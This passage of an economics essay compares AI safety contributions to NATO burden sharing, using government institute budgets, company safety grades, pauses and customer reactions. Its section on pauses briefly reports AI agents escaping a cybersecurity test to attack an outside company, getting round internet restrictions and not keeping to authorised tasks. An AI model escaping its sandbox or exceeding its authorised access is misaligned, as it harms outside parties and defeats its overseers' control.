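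Later studies compared burdens and benefits with a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the gaps between them by size, then adds up the ranks separately for allies that pay too much and allies that pay too little. If one sum is far smaller than the other, burdens and benefits do not match.

This test is easy to pass. In 1999, by Sandler and Shimizu's figures, the United States paid 55.5% of NATO's military spending and received about 26% of the benefits, while Canada paid 2% and received 17%, mostly because of its long coastline. The test still showed no significant mismatch, because it counts the United States as only one of 18 allies. Earlier work using the test also found no significant mismatch in 1965, when the correlation between size and burden still suggested that small allies were free riding. Passing the test is therefore weak evidence for the joint-product model, though failing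 it would be more informative.

### What changed after flexible response?

In 1967 NATO officially adopted the doctrine of flexible response, which gave conventional forces a larger role. Because these forces bring more private benefits than nuclear missiles do, the joint-product model predicts less free riding after 1967.

The correlations fit this prediction well. Sandler and Shimizu review five earlier studies, which together cover 1950 to 1999. The studies generally find a significant correlation between size and burden until about 1967 and almost none afterwards. In 1984, Murdoch and Sandler estimated how an ally's spending depended on its income and on the other allies' previous spending, and allowed the second effect to change with the new doctrine. Allies' responses to one another's spending became more positive after the doctrine changed, as one would expect if different kinds of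 force had become complements.

The timing fits the change in doctrine less closely than this suggests, because one of the five studies, by Bruce Russett, found that the correlation was already declining after 1961, six years before the doctrine became official. NATO also changed its doctrine only once in this period, so other events of the 1960s could have contributed. After 1967 a member's size was a poor predictor of its burden, but the original pattern did not reverse. The model predicts this when private benefits are large but roughly proportional to size.

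### Has free riding returned?

Sandler and Shimizu expected the pattern to shift again after 1999, as NATO took in new members and fought in distant places such as Afghanistan. Stability in a distant region benefits every ally, including those that send no troops, so these missions should have made free riding easier.

Sandler and Shimizu's evidence is mixed. The simple correlation between size and burden was not significant in any year from 1999 to 2010. It was almost zero in 2009 and rose to 0.27 in 2010, when many of the poorer allies cut their budgets. But after 2002, burdens and benefits no longer matched, even on the lenient Wilcoxon test. The United States' share of military spending had risen to about 70% by 2010 without a comparable rise in its share of the benefits, although Sandler and Shimizu note that some of that spending served American interests outside NATO. When they added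 foreign aid and payments for UN peacekeeping to military spending, and controlled for other influences on defence, large allies carried a disproportionate burden from 2004 onwards.

For the following years, two studies reached opposite conclusions. *NATO at 70* (Kim and Sandler, 2020) found clear evidence that small allies were exploiting large ones between 2011 and 2017. *Free riding in NATO after the Rise of Russia* (Pedersen, Ohrt and Svendsen, 2023) covered 2009 to 2019 and found a significant correlation only in 2012. The disagreement may be smaller than it looks, because the second study's correlations for 2011 to 2015 lie between 0.30 and 0.40, close to the threshold for significance in a group of this size. When the study compares allies with similar income per head, the correlation is significant in most years up to 2017. It is no longer significant when the study also holds exposed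 borders constant, but large countries tend to have long borders, so this step may remove part of the effect of size.

Other studies test for free riding by estimating whether an ally spends less when the others spend more, usually giving extra weight to nearby allies. Kim and Sandler (2024), in *NATO Security Burden Sharing, 1991–2020*, found that allies did spend less, using a spending total that again includes foreign aid and peacekeeping. This doesn't contradict the weak correlations, since large and small allies could all cut back in the same proportion.

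NATO members spend less on defense when their allies spend more, but the percentage cut is smaller than the allies' increase. *A spatiotemporal analysis of NATO member states' defense spending* (Kuokštytė and Kuokštis 2024) covers 27 allies up to 2021 and accounts for how slowly military budgets change. If all the other allies permanently raise their spending by 1%, an ally's own spending is 0.21% to 0.31% lower after 15 years. The first-year effect is much smaller, at about 0.02% in the longest dataset. The results hold without the United States.

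Kuokštytė and Kuokštis conclude that concern about free riding may have been justified. But the estimated response is tiny by the standards of the pure public-good model. If an ally accounts for 1% of NATO's spending, a 1% increase by all the others is almost as large as its entire military budget. If it treated their spending as a substitute for its own, and would put 5 cents of any extra dollar into defence, it would cut that budget by about 94%. The estimates imply a cut of about 0.3%, or a third of a cent for every extra dollar the others spend. The comparison is rough because a dollar spent far away protects less than one spent next door. Even so, most of what small allies spend on defence serves some purpose that their allies' spending does not.

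Researchers who apply the joint-product model to alliances seldom measure private benefits directly. They infer them from NATO's doctrine, or even from the spending pattern itself. Kim and Sandler, for example, take the correlation for 2011–2017 as a sign that defence had become purely public. If a weak correlation indicates private benefits and a strong one indicates public benefits, neither result could count against the model.

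### Do small allies pay for prestige?

Olson used the term "selective incentive" for a reward or punishment that depends on whether a member contributes, such as the farmers' insurance discount. Pedersen and colleagues cite research suggesting that small allies such as Denmark and Norway joined American-led operations partly to gain status as loyal and useful partners. A related argument is that small allies, which cannot defend themselves without the United States, fear abandonment and contribute to remain worth defending.

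These incentives are similar to the diplomatic benefits that a small country might get from contributing to AI safety, but Pedersen and colleagues do not measure them. They calculate each ally's "net gain" as its share of the benefits, estimated as before from GDP, population and exposed borders, minus its share of NATO's spending. Every ally has a positive net gain except the United States, whose share of the spending is about 40 percentage points larger than its share of the benefits. They conclude that a positive net gain gives small allies an incentive to contribute.

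That conclusion does not follow, because a country has a positive net gain when it pays less than its share of the benefits, as a free rider does. NATO would still protect the country's people and industry if the country paid less, so most of this gain isn't a reward for contributing. Their finding that small allies spend more than the pure public-good model predicts is sound. But the allies' motive could be prestige, fear of abandonment or the defence of their own territory, and the measure does not separate these.

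### Why do the Baltic states now spend the most?

In recent years, several of NATO's smaller members have overtaken the United States in defence spending as a percentage of GDP, as the table shows. The 2010 figures come from Sandler and Shimizu, and the 2019 figures from Pedersen and colleagues. The 2025 and 2026 figures are NATO estimates, the first published by bne IntelliNews in *All Nato members reach 2% GDP defence spending for the first time* and the second by ICDS (2026), an Estonian think tank. Definitions differ slightly between the earlier and later columns.

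| Country | 2010 | 2019 | 2025, first estimate | 2026, estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lithuania | 1.2 | 2.0 | 4.0 | 5.3 |
| Estonia | 1.8 | 2.1 | 3.4 | 5.1 |
| Latvia | 1.2 | 2.0 | 3.7 | 4.9 |
| Poland | 1.8 | 2.0 | 4.3 | 4.7 |
| United States | 4.6 | 3.4 | 3.2 | over 3.0 |

The exploitation hypothesis now fails for these four countries, each of which carries a heavier burden than the largest ally, but it has not failed for NATO as a whole. The Brussels Times' *Big rise in defence spending by NATO members in 2025* put the United States at 52% of NATO's GDP and 60% of its military spending that year. Small members also don't generally spend heavily. ICDS lists Slovenia at 1.6% of GDP for 2026 and ten other allies only slightly above 2%.

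Small size therefore does not explain the Baltic figures, but closeness to Russia might. The Baltic states and Poland, unlike Slovenia, border Russia. The borders were the same in 2010, when Latvia and Lithuania spent only 1.2%, so spending must have risen because the danger has grown or because these governments take it more seriously. Russia annexed Crimea in 2014 and began its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022.

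Threat and private benefit are compatible explanations. A threat may increase a country's demand for the alliance's overall protection, which is a public good, or it may increase the value of having forces on its own soil, which is largely a private benefit. The second effect seems more important for the Baltic states. In 2019 Lithuania spent $1.1 billion on defence and the United States spent $732 billion. If Lithuania had spent five times as much, the alliance's total would have risen by less than half of one per cent. Such an increase would do little to strengthen NATO as a whole, but Lithuania would have good reason to make it if a soldier in Lithuania protects the country better than a soldier in Portugal does. The same soldier also protects Poland and Germany, so the benefit is not purely private.

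American pressure is the main alternative explanation. Donald Trump has pushed the allies to spend more and has hinted that the United States might leave. In June 2025 they promised to spend 5% of GDP by 2035, with 3.5% for core defence and the rest for broader security. Pressure on everyone can't by itself explain why Lithuania spends over three times as much as Slovenia, but it may have more effect on the countries that depend most on American protection. If they expect less of that protection, they have reason to spend more under either model, because they expect fewer spillins. They might also spend more to keep the United States committed, which would make that commitment a selective incentive. These motives probably reinforce one another, and spending totals alone can't separate them.

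### What carries over to AI safety?

Contributions to NATO's infrastructure are the closest historical match to a small country's contributions to AI safety. In both cases the sums are small enough relative to national income that a small country can become a prominent contributor, and some of the money pays for facilities and jobs at home. But NATO's members had agreed how to divide the costs, and Olson and Zeckhauser thought this agreement mattered more than the private benefits. Governments have no comparable formula for AI safety, so a small country that funds it usually bears the full cost of whatever it adds.

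The small allies with the heaviest burdens had a different reason to spend, because money spent at home bought something that allies would not supply. Portugal had a war of its own, and the Baltic states have a dangerous neighbour. AI has no obvious front line, and a country gains little special protection by doing the safety research itself. Some governments may still need expertise at home, for instance to test models in their own language or to protect their own networks. Without such a need, private benefits would have to come from elsewhere, such as customers, influence or status, and the alliance studies have hardly measured those.

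These tests will be hard to repeat for AI safety, which has no standard measure of contributions. NATO has a common definition of defence spending that covers staff, equipment and infrastructure, and researchers can divide the total by GDP for every member and year. Even with such data, adding foreign aid and peacekeeping changed the answer for 2004. In AI safety, a government might report the budget of its AI safety institute, while a company might count salaries, computing power or revenue lost by delaying a product, and these figures can't be combined into one total.

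AI safety also has few contributors and only a few years of data. When Olson and Zeckhauser tested foreign aid from 12 countries, the correlation had to reach 0.506 to be significant, but in one of their two datasets it was 0.439. With a dozen AI safety institutes, a relationship between size and burden would likewise be hard to tell from chance unless it were very strong.

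## Do small actors contribute more than their share to AI safety?

In AI safety, the closest thing to a defence budget is the budget of a country's AI safety institute, the government body that tests advanced AI models and studies their risks. By this measure, some smaller countries carry a heavier burden than the United States. But institute budgets leave out whatever AI companies spend on safety, and most of the largest AI companies are American.

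### What do governments spend?

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) is part of the science and technology department, DSIT, whose research spending plans (DSIT, 2025) give it £66 million for 2025/26 and £60 million a year for the next four years. HM Treasury, the finance ministry, promised a further £120 million in *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026). If the government spreads this evenly over the three financial years from 2027/28, the budget will rise from £60 million to £100 million a year.

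The American counterpart, until recently called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) lists its 2026 budget as $11.0 million and the government's 2027 request as $28.0 million. At the exchange rate in Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*, £60 million is about $80 million, or seven times the 2026 American budget.

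Canada promised C$50 million over five years when it set up its AI safety institute in 2024. Singapore gave the role of AI safety institute to its Digital Trust Centre, which it had founded in 2022 with S$50 million. These are founding commitments and may have changed since. The table assumes that Singapore's money covers five years.

| Country | Annual budget | GDP in 2025, rounded | Budget per million of GDP |
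|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | £60 million | £3 trillion | £20 |
| Singapore | S$10 million | S$0.75 trillion | S$13 |
| Canada | C$10 million | C$3.2 trillion | C$3 |
| United States | $11 million | $30 trillion | $0.37 |

The UK's £60 million is £20 for every £1 million of its £3 trillion GDP. The US figure is 37 cents for every $1 million, so the British burden is about 55 times as large.

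Other institutes are harder to compare. Japan and South Korea run theirs inside larger technology agencies. The EU's AI Office also enforces the EU's AI law, so its budget pays for much besides safety research. China's counterpart is an association of existing universities and research institutes, which have their own budgets. Staff numbers are also hard to compare. AISI had more than 100 technical staff, according to DSIT's annual report for 2025–26, while the AI Office's total of more than 125 in 2025 included lawyers and economists.

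For the four countries in the table, the rank correlation between GDP and burden is −0.4, whereas the exploitation hypothesis predicts a positive one. Four countries are too few for this to mean much, because only a perfectly reversed ranking would be significant at the 5% level. This ranking isn't perfectly reversed, since the UK has a much larger economy than Canada or Singapore but carries the heaviest burden.

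### Does the choice of denominator matter?

The UK spends more outright than the United States and is smaller by any sensible measure, so its burden is heavier whichever measure is used. The choice of measure changes only the gap, which is the ratio of the two budgets (about 7.3) multiplied by the ratio of the two countries' sizes. The United States is about 7.5 times as large by GDP, which makes the British burden about 55 times as heavy. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* put private AI investment in 2024 at $109.1 billion in the United States and $4.5 billion in the UK. The United States is about 24 times as large by that measure, which makes the British burden about 175 times as heavy.

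Whether the UK counts as a small actor depends on how size is measured. It has one of the world's largest economies but does only a small share of the work on the most capable AI models. GDP seems the better proxy for how much a country values the public benefit of AI safety, since a rich and populous country has more to lose from an AI disaster whether or not it builds any AI. By GDP, the UK is a large actor, like France.

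AI investment is a better guide to who creates the danger and who profits from it, but using it to measure size exaggerates the generosity of countries with hardly any AI industry. It divides their contributions by a number close to zero, so a government that lent one researcher to an international project would appear to carry an enormous burden. Shares of the world's computing power would have the same defect.

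### What do the institute budgets leave out?

The American figure understates what NIST spends on AI. Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 appropriations tech funding in Commerce Justice and Science bill* quotes the instructions Congress attached to the 2026 budget, which set aside at least $55 million for NIST's AI research and measurement work, including up to $10 million for the centre. Members of Congress repeat both figures in *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026). The think tank IFP estimates the centre's funding at about $15 million because it also counts part of a government loan.

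If all $55 million counts as AI safety, the American burden rises to about $1.80 per $1 million of GDP. The British burden is still eleven times as large, but Canada's is less than twice as large, and a few differences in accounting could erase that gap. To match the UK, the United States would have to spend about $600 million a year. Some of its defence and intelligence agencies may also work on AI safety, but they would need to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on it to close the gap with the UK.

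The British figure is incomplete too. It leaves out AISI's priority access to publicly funded computers and the government's spending on AI security outside the institute. techUK's *Budget Bytes*, a summary by the British technology industry's trade association, lists more than £415 million for AI security in the 2026 Budget, of which AISI gets £120 million. The rest includes £165 million for protection against biological threats, £70 million for a centre that will look for weaknesses in computer systems, and £60 million for a "cyber shield". Professional Security's *Budget comments* mentions another £40 million for a unit to investigate incidents involving rogue AI agents.

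Most of this extra money should be left out of the comparison. Spending counts as a contribution to AI safety only if it also protects others, and defending British networks is mainly a private benefit to Britain that does little for Canadians. Biological surveillance falls somewhere in between, since an outbreak that British scientists catch early may never reach another country.

The same test applies to the institutes' own work. NIST wants the extra $17 million for 2027 partly to test AI systems for cyber, chemical and biological threats. But Gates and Szakal also list among its aims America's "technological and marketplace dominance over foreign competitors". The centre has stopped publishing its research, according to AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026). Unpublished tests may still make a model safer if its developer acts on them, but other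 countries can't learn from them. AISI, by contrast, lets anyone download Inspect, its software for testing AI models, for free. DSIT describes AISI as an international reference point, though that is the department's judgement of its own institute.

Some British programmes also spend money that doesn't come from British taxpayers. The Alignment Project, which AISI leads, funds research on making AI systems act as their makers intend. It has more than £27 million for about 60 projects, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. Crediting the whole sum to British taxpayers would overstate their burden.

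Countries can also contribute people. The *International AI Safety Report* lists nine AISI staff in its secretariat and five from Mila, an AI institute in Quebec. The governments of Kenya, Rwanda and China were among those that nominated advisers. The United States government nominated nobody, but many of the writers work at American universities.

### What do AI companies disclose?

Companies publish far more about their safety policies than about what those policies cost. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated a frontier safety framework in 2025. These documents explain how a developer plans to manage the risks of more capable models. Most are voluntary, and a company can write one without spending much on carrying it out.

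A company's own statements are usually the only source for how much staff, money and computing power it devotes to safety, and they can be unreliable. In 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to a new team working on the control of superhuman AI. *Fortune* reported the following year that the team, which OpenAI had since dissolved, never received it. Even accurate figures would be hard to interpret, because the same work may make a model both safer and more useful to customers.

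Independent comparisons are therefore based on practices instead of spending. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, grades leading developers in its AI Safety Index. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) reproduces scores from the summer 2025 index for the "existential safety" category, which covers a company's plans and research for controlling AI systems that match or exceed human abilities.

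| Developer | Score | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1.0 | D |
| Google DeepMind | 0.77 | D− |
| OpenAI | 0.67 | F |
| Meta | 0.33 | F |
| xAI | 0.23 | F |
| Zhipu AI | 0 | F |
| DeepSeek | 0 | F |

The December 2025 edition again ranked Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind above the other companies, and again no company scored above a D for existential safety.

Size does not explain these scores well. Google and Meta are both very large, yet Google's AI laboratory scored more than twice as high as Meta. Zhipu AI and DeepSeek are much smaller than either and scored zero. Only Anthropic resembles a small actor doing more than its share. In mid-2025 it had much less revenue than OpenAI and a tiny fraction of Google's.

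Even that case is weak, because a score measures the quality of a company's preparations, and a company that buys twice as much safety research does not get twice the score. Dividing the scores by revenue would therefore make no sense, and nobody can calculate Anthropic's burden without spending figures.

Anthropic is also no longer small, so any safety spending it does in 2026 comes from one of the largest AI developers. Reuters reported in August 2026 that its annualised revenue (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) had passed $65 billion. In the same month, *The Business Times* put OpenAI's at more than $40 billion.

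### What do pauses cost?

The most visible safety measures of 2026 do not appear in any safety budget. In July, OpenAI's agents broke out of a cybersecurity test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks. It also kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August (OpenAI, 2026, *Path to Astra*). In September, after an agent in training got round its internet restrictions, OpenAI announced a wider pause covering its most capable models. Reuters, citing *The Wall Street Journal*, then reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a new model that had not reliably kept to its authorised tasks in internal tests.

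Anthropic's models had also broken into outside organisations during tests. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, Anthropic (2026) said it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

Neither company has said what its pauses cost, but a rough estimate suggests the cost could exceed an institute's budget. At $40 billion a year, OpenAI takes in about $1.5 billion every two weeks. If a two-week delay eventually cost it 5% of that, the loss would be about $77 million, nearly as much as AISI gets in a year. The 5% is an assumption, and the real figure could be lower if the company catches up later, or much higher if customers move to a rival.

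A pause also brings the company private benefits. It may prevent another attack, a lawsuit or stricter regulation, so the company gives up part of the revenue for its own protection. Small developers and countries without a frontier company have no frontier training to pause, so any measure of contributions that omits restraint will understate what large actors give.

### Is fixing one's own hazard a contribution?

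OpenAI's pauses addressed dangers that its own agents had created, so it seems odd to count the pauses as a contribution to everyone else's safety. This problem does not arise for NATO, whose members did not create the Soviet army they were defending against.

Whether a developer contributes to safety by adding safeguards to its own model depends on the baseline. Suppose a new model would cause other people $100 million of expected harm, and its developer spends $10 million on safeguards that reduce this to $40 million. Other people are then $60 million better off than if the model had been released without safeguards, but $40 million worse off than if nobody had built it.

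The release without safeguards is the right baseline for predicting behaviour. Once a company has decided to build the model, it will tend to spend too little on safeguards, for the same reason the farmers didn't pay their dues. If the law made the company pay for all the harm, safeguards would mostly save it its own money, so it would have a financial reason to buy them.

To judge whether an actor contributes more than its fair share, it is better to use a world without its AI model as the baseline. Otherwise, the most dangerous companies can look the most generous. If one developer creates ten times as much risk as another and each removes the same fraction of its own risk, the first appears to contribute ten times as much, even though it also leaves ten times as much risk behind.

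OpenAI's pauses therefore count as contributions in judging whether companies underspend, but not in judging whether they deserve thanks. Two other contributions, also from large companies, count for both purposes. OpenAI's £5.6 million for the Alignment Project pays for research that other developers can use. OpenAI and Anthropic have also offered a new British biosecurity laboratory AI model credits worth up to £200 million, although the credits probably cost the companies less than that to provide.

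AISI's work mostly passes the stricter test as well. By DSIT's count, AISI has tested more than 30 advanced models, and most of the leading developers are foreign. The main exception is Google DeepMind, which is based in London but has an American owner.

### Why does it matter who contributes nothing?

The budget table includes only countries that have founded an institute, and most of the world's 190 or so states have not. Looking only at founders would therefore overstate how much countries typically contribute.

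Singapore's burden is about S$13 per S$1 million of GDP, against 37 cents per $1 million in the United States. But if Singapore were grouped with 36 countries of the same size that spent nothing, the group's average burden would be lower than the American one. Seven such countries would be enough if all $55 million of NIST's AI money counted toward the American burden. Singapore's high burden is therefore weak evidence about small states in general.

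Companies pose the same problem. The safety index grades only a few leading developers, and most small firms that build on AI models publish no safety research. Some may have little to publish, because they adapt a model that a larger company has already tested. But if a study compared Anthropic in its early years with OpenAI and Google and ignored every other start-up, its example of a small actor would have been selected for being unusual.

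The joint-product model can account for these differences only if contributors receive some private benefit that similar non-contributors do not. A benefit available to both Denmark and Singapore can't by itself explain why only one of them funds an institute.

### Which claims survive?

The best-supported claim is that the British government carries a heavier burden than the American government. This holds whether spending is compared with GDP or with AI investment, even if all of NIST's AI work counts. It would also hold after the planned American increase. At $28 million, the US centre would cost about 93 cents per $1 million of GDP, while the British institute would cost £20 per £1 million of GDP even without its new money. AP notes that putting the centre closer to the White House might bring it more funding, but matching the British share would take an enormous increase.

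This reversal holds between the two governments, but it may not hold between the two countries as a whole. The United States would match the British burden if its public and private contributors together spent about $600 million a year. Anthropic alone would exceed that if it devoted 1% of its annualised revenue to safety work that also protects others, though nobody outside the company can check whether it does. British companies would add to the UK's total too, but the American AI industry is so much larger that counting companies could plausibly change the ranking.

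Singapore's government also appears to carry a heavier burden than the US government, though this depends on a founding budget and an assumed period of five years. Canada's lead is small enough that a different definition of what counts as a contribution could erase it. Among companies, the evidence does not establish that small developers contribute more than their share, and the only promising example has since become a large developer.

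Small actors thus do not generally contribute more than their share to AI safety. A few governments, including the UK's, spend unusually heavily for the size of their economies, but the UK's economy is not small.

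## Does a reputation for safety bring customers and staff?

A company that spends more on safety than its rivals may recover some of the money if customers prefer its products, or if researchers will work there for less. Either gain would be a private benefit. But customers and researchers can reward safety work only if they can recognise it.

### How can buyers tell that a model is safe?

A buyer who tries an AI model soon learns whether it writes good code. Its safety is harder to judge, because a model can work well for months and then fail badly in a situation that nobody had tested. Askell and colleagues compare this to aviation software, which consumers cannot evaluate for themselves. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) uses the economists' term "credence good" for a product whose quality buyers cannot verify even after using it.

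Buyers who can't tell safe models from unsafe ones will pay the same for both. A careful developer therefore needs a signal that buyers can observe and that a careless developer would find too expensive or difficult to copy. It could invite outside auditors, publish the results of safety tests, or seek certification to ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how organisations manage AI.

Suppose that a developer earns an extra profit of *P* if buyers believe it is safe, and that an audit costs *c*. A safe developer always passes, and an unsafe one passes with probability *r*. The safe developer will pay for the audit if *c* is no more than *P*. The unsafe one will stay away if its expected gain, *rP*, is less than *c*. The audit therefore separates the two when

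*rP* < *c* ≤ *P*.

If *P* is $10 million and the audit costs $4 million, an unsafe developer with a 30% chance of passing doesn't apply, because its expected gain of $3 million is less than the cost of the audit. If a lenient auditor would pass it 60% of the time, its expected gain rises to $6 million and it applies too, so buyers learn less from a certificate. And if buyers cared so little about safety that *P* was only $3 million, even the safe developer would not apply.

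A signal also fails if it measures the wrong thing. An ISO/IEC 42001 auditor examines how a company manages its AI work, so a company with excellent procedures on paper could be certified and still release a dangerous model. Published test scores have a similar weakness, because developers can train models to do well on the tests. Dave and colleagues simulated a market in which six developers compete for 51 groups of customers. Keeping the test questions and their weighting secret brought scores closer to customers' satisfaction on most tests, but widened the gap on a few. Dave and colleagues set many of the simulation's values by hand and offer it as a source of hypotheses, so the simulation can't show how often real tests mislead buyers.

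An insurer's willingness to cover an AI product may be a better signal, since the insurer loses money if it misjudges the risk. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, whose author works for an AI insurance company, lists several start-ups and established insurers that offer such cover. So far, these policies cover only small and medium-sized product accidents, so they may reassure customers about their own losses without revealing much about the risk of a catastrophe.

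Signals with a fixed cost favour large sellers. If a reputation for safety raises profit by 1% of sales, it is worth $10 million to a developer with sales of $1 billion and $200,000 to one with sales of $20 million. Only the larger developer would pay $4 million for an audit.

### Why is trust only partly private?

When customers can't judge individual products, they may judge the whole industry. A careless developer then benefits from its rivals' good reputation and can ruin that reputation for all of them. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* describes this shared reputation as a public good and uses nuclear power as its main precedent. The accidents at Three Mile Island in 1979 and Fukushima in 2011 each damaged an entire national industry, and after Fukushima, Japan shut down nearly all its reactors for several years.

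The damage from an accident is private if customers move to another seller and shared if they stop buying altogether. Dave and colleagues simulated private damage, with a developer suffering a lasting loss of market share after a critical incident. They drew on cases from other industries, including the aircraft maker Boeing and the diabetes drug Avandia. Damage can also be shared, as when demand for air travel as a whole has fallen after fatal crashes. A developer that earns extra sales from a reputation for safety could lose them after a single accident. This risk makes the developer's promises more credible, but it also makes the reputation a riskier asset.

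As in the Atlantis example, the shared part of a reputation gives large companies a stronger reason to contribute than small ones. If a serious accident would cost the AI industry $10 billion in sales, spread in proportion to market share, preventing it would save $4 billion for a developer with 40% of the market and $200 million for one with 2%.

American nuclear operators found a way to give each of them a private reason to protect part of this shared interest. After Three Mile Island, they set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects plants and grades their operators. The industry's mutual insurer covers only members of the institute and uses the inspections to set premiums, so an operator that neglects safety may pay more for insurance, whatever happens to the industry's reputation. The federal regulator can also revoke the licence of an operator that ignores its peers.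 The AI industry's Frontier Model Forum, which several leading developers belong to, has far less power over its members than the institute does.

### Will customers pay for safety?

The most detailed evidence on what users would pay concerns privacy. *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* (Zou, 2026) surveyed 1,999 American adults who use AI assistants. Each respondent chose six times between two hypothetical plans that differed in price and in how the provider treated users' conversations. Raising the price by a dollar a month made people about 1 percentage point less likely to choose a plan, and letting human reviewers read conversations made them 11.6 points less likely. The ratio of these effects implies that respondents valued avoiding human review at about $11.20 a month, rising to $15.24 for highly sensitive tasks. They valued avoiding sponsored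 answers at $6.46 and keeping their conversations out of training data at $2.97.

These sums are substantial, but the choices were hypothetical. More than 80% of respondents were concerned about how companies use their conversations, but only 18% had ever paid for a plan with better privacy protection. Ignorance may be part of the reason, since about 60% did not know whether their assistant's provider trained models on what they typed. Other things being equal, respondents who did know used 0.34 more privacy tools, about twice the difference associated with one more point of concern on a five-point scale. This suggests that clear information can matter more than additional worry.

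Wang, Min and colleagues (2025) ran a similar experiment with 957 women from a hospital in China's Hebei Province, reported in *Women's Preferences and Willingness to Pay for AI Chatbots in Women's Health*. The women strongly preferred a chatbot whose answers were always accurate. But accuracy and privacy both protect the person who pays for them. Neither experiment measures what customers would pay to protect a stranger from an AI-assisted cyberattack, which is closer to the public benefit at issue here.

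Concern for safety in general may not change which AI responses people reward. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) compares people's stated priorities with the responses they favour, and finds no clear link between valuing safety and rewarding refusals or cautious wording. The estimates were positive, but the strongest had a p-value of 0.055 before correction for multiple tests and 0.44 afterwards. A modest effect remains possible. Refusals are also a poor measure of safety, since a model may refuse harmless requests.

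Studies of safety labels disagree too. In *The impact of labeling automotive AI as "trustworthy" or "reliable"* (2024), calling a car's AI "trustworthy" had no significant effect on whether people believed it would serve their interests. *Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025) cites one study that found labels increased trust in AI and another that found no increase. This may be because labels help only when trust is low to begin with. *Formal verification for robo-advisors* (2025) describes research in which a label raised trust up to a tipping point and had no further effect on systems that already seemed trustworthy. If so, certification would do more for an unknown developer than for a famous one, which might partly offset the disadvantage of its fixed cost. The same paper mentions studies of online shops in which a seal of approval increased customers' trust, but more trust does not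 necessarily lead to more sales.

Some business customers need evidence of safety before they can buy. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) argues that banks, hospitals, law firms and public bodies require documented data handling, systems that they can audit, and a supplier that they can hold liable. A free model downloaded from the internet meets few of these requirements. Meeting them can be worth a great deal to a seller who would otherwise be excluded, but once a seller qualifies, further safety work may bring no more sales. Most of the requirements protect the customer rather than the public.

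A developer may escape blame when its model causes harm. Many people use AI through another company's product and don't know whose model it runs on. Tsoy assumes that the developer suffers no direct loss of reputation from accidents, because it is hard to assign responsibility when other companies adapt and deploy the model. The assumption is too strong for a developer as well known as OpenAI or Anthropic, but more plausible for a small one that few end users have heard of.

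A widely trusted assistant can also have few users. In Zou's survey, 59% of respondents who ranked both Anthropic's assistant, Claude, and ChatGPT for trust placed Claude higher, as did 66% of those who ranked both Claude and Google's Gemini. Yet Claude was the main assistant for only 7% of users, against 58% for ChatGPT. Of the people who had heard of Claude but did not use it, 41% ranked it among their three most trusted assistants, compared with 76% of its users. Either using Claude builds trust or people who already trust it are more likely to use it. Both explanations are a problem for a small developer, because its reputation may be strongest among the customers it already has.

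### What happened when Anthropic refused the Pentagon?

In February 2026, Anthropic gave up government business over limits on how Claude could be used, and customers had a chance to respond. The US Defense Department wanted permission for "all lawful use", while Anthropic insisted on excluding domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons (Fortune, 2026). The government cancelled its contracts with Anthropic and designated the company a supply-chain risk, which bars defence contractors from using Claude in their work for the department. OpenAI signed a contract instead.

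The refusal was public and expensive, as a good signal should be. It can also count as a contribution to AI safety, since the limits would mainly protect people who are not Anthropic's customers. But according to 9to5Mac, OpenAI claimed to have secured the same safeguards, which made the signal less clear.

Customers reacted within days. Lee (2026), in *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War*, gives estimates from the analytics company Sensor Tower. Almost four times as many Americans uninstalled ChatGPT on 28 February as on the day before. Claude's US downloads rose by 37% on 27 February and by 51% the next day, and it became the most downloaded app in Apple's US store. Downloads of Gemini, which was not involved in the dispute, rose by only 9%. But ChatGPT had just 2% fewer daily US users than a week earlier, and its mobile audience was still 60 times as large as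 Claude's.

Claude had been gaining users before the dispute. Sensor Tower ranked it 124th in Apple's US store on 28 January. In EMARKETER's *Claude surges past ChatGPT on iOS*, an Anthropic spokesperson said it was 42nd on 8 February and had been in the top ten almost every day since. *The Inference Bottleneck* (2026) reports that visits to Claude's website rose from 203 million in January to 288 million in February and 722 million in March. The March increase was too large and lasted too long to be only a weekend's protest, although some of it probably continued the earlier growth. Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* (2026) called the long-term effect on the business unclear, but *Pathways to AGI* (2026) suggests that Anthropic's mission and its market interests may be better aligned than critics had assumed.

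That conclusion leaves out the customers that Anthropic stood to lose. Its finance chief, Krishna Rao, said in court filings that the government's actions could reduce 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars", including hundreds of millions from defence work (The Standard, *Anthropic executives say Pentagon blacklisting could hit billions in sales harm reputation*). A lawyer for the company told a judge that more than 100 business customers had expressed doubts about continuing to work with it (Deccan Chronicle, *Anthropic Tells Judge Billions at Stake If US Shuns AI Tool*). Anthropic had a reason to stress the damage, because it was asking the courts to suspend the designation. A California judge granted its request, but a court in Washington refused a similar one (Axios, *Anthropic: No "kill switch" for AI in classified settings*, April 2026).

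*The Inference Bottleneck* attributes about a fifth of Anthropic's revenue to Claude's own website and app, or roughly $6 billion a year at the March rate. A loss of $2 billion elsewhere would cancel a one-third increase in that revenue. The app downloads are good evidence that some consumers reward a company for refusing certain uses of its model, but they don't show that the refusal brought in as much revenue as it lost. Some of those consumers may also have been protesting against the government or the military, with little interest in AI safety.

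### Does Anthropic's revenue show that safety sells?

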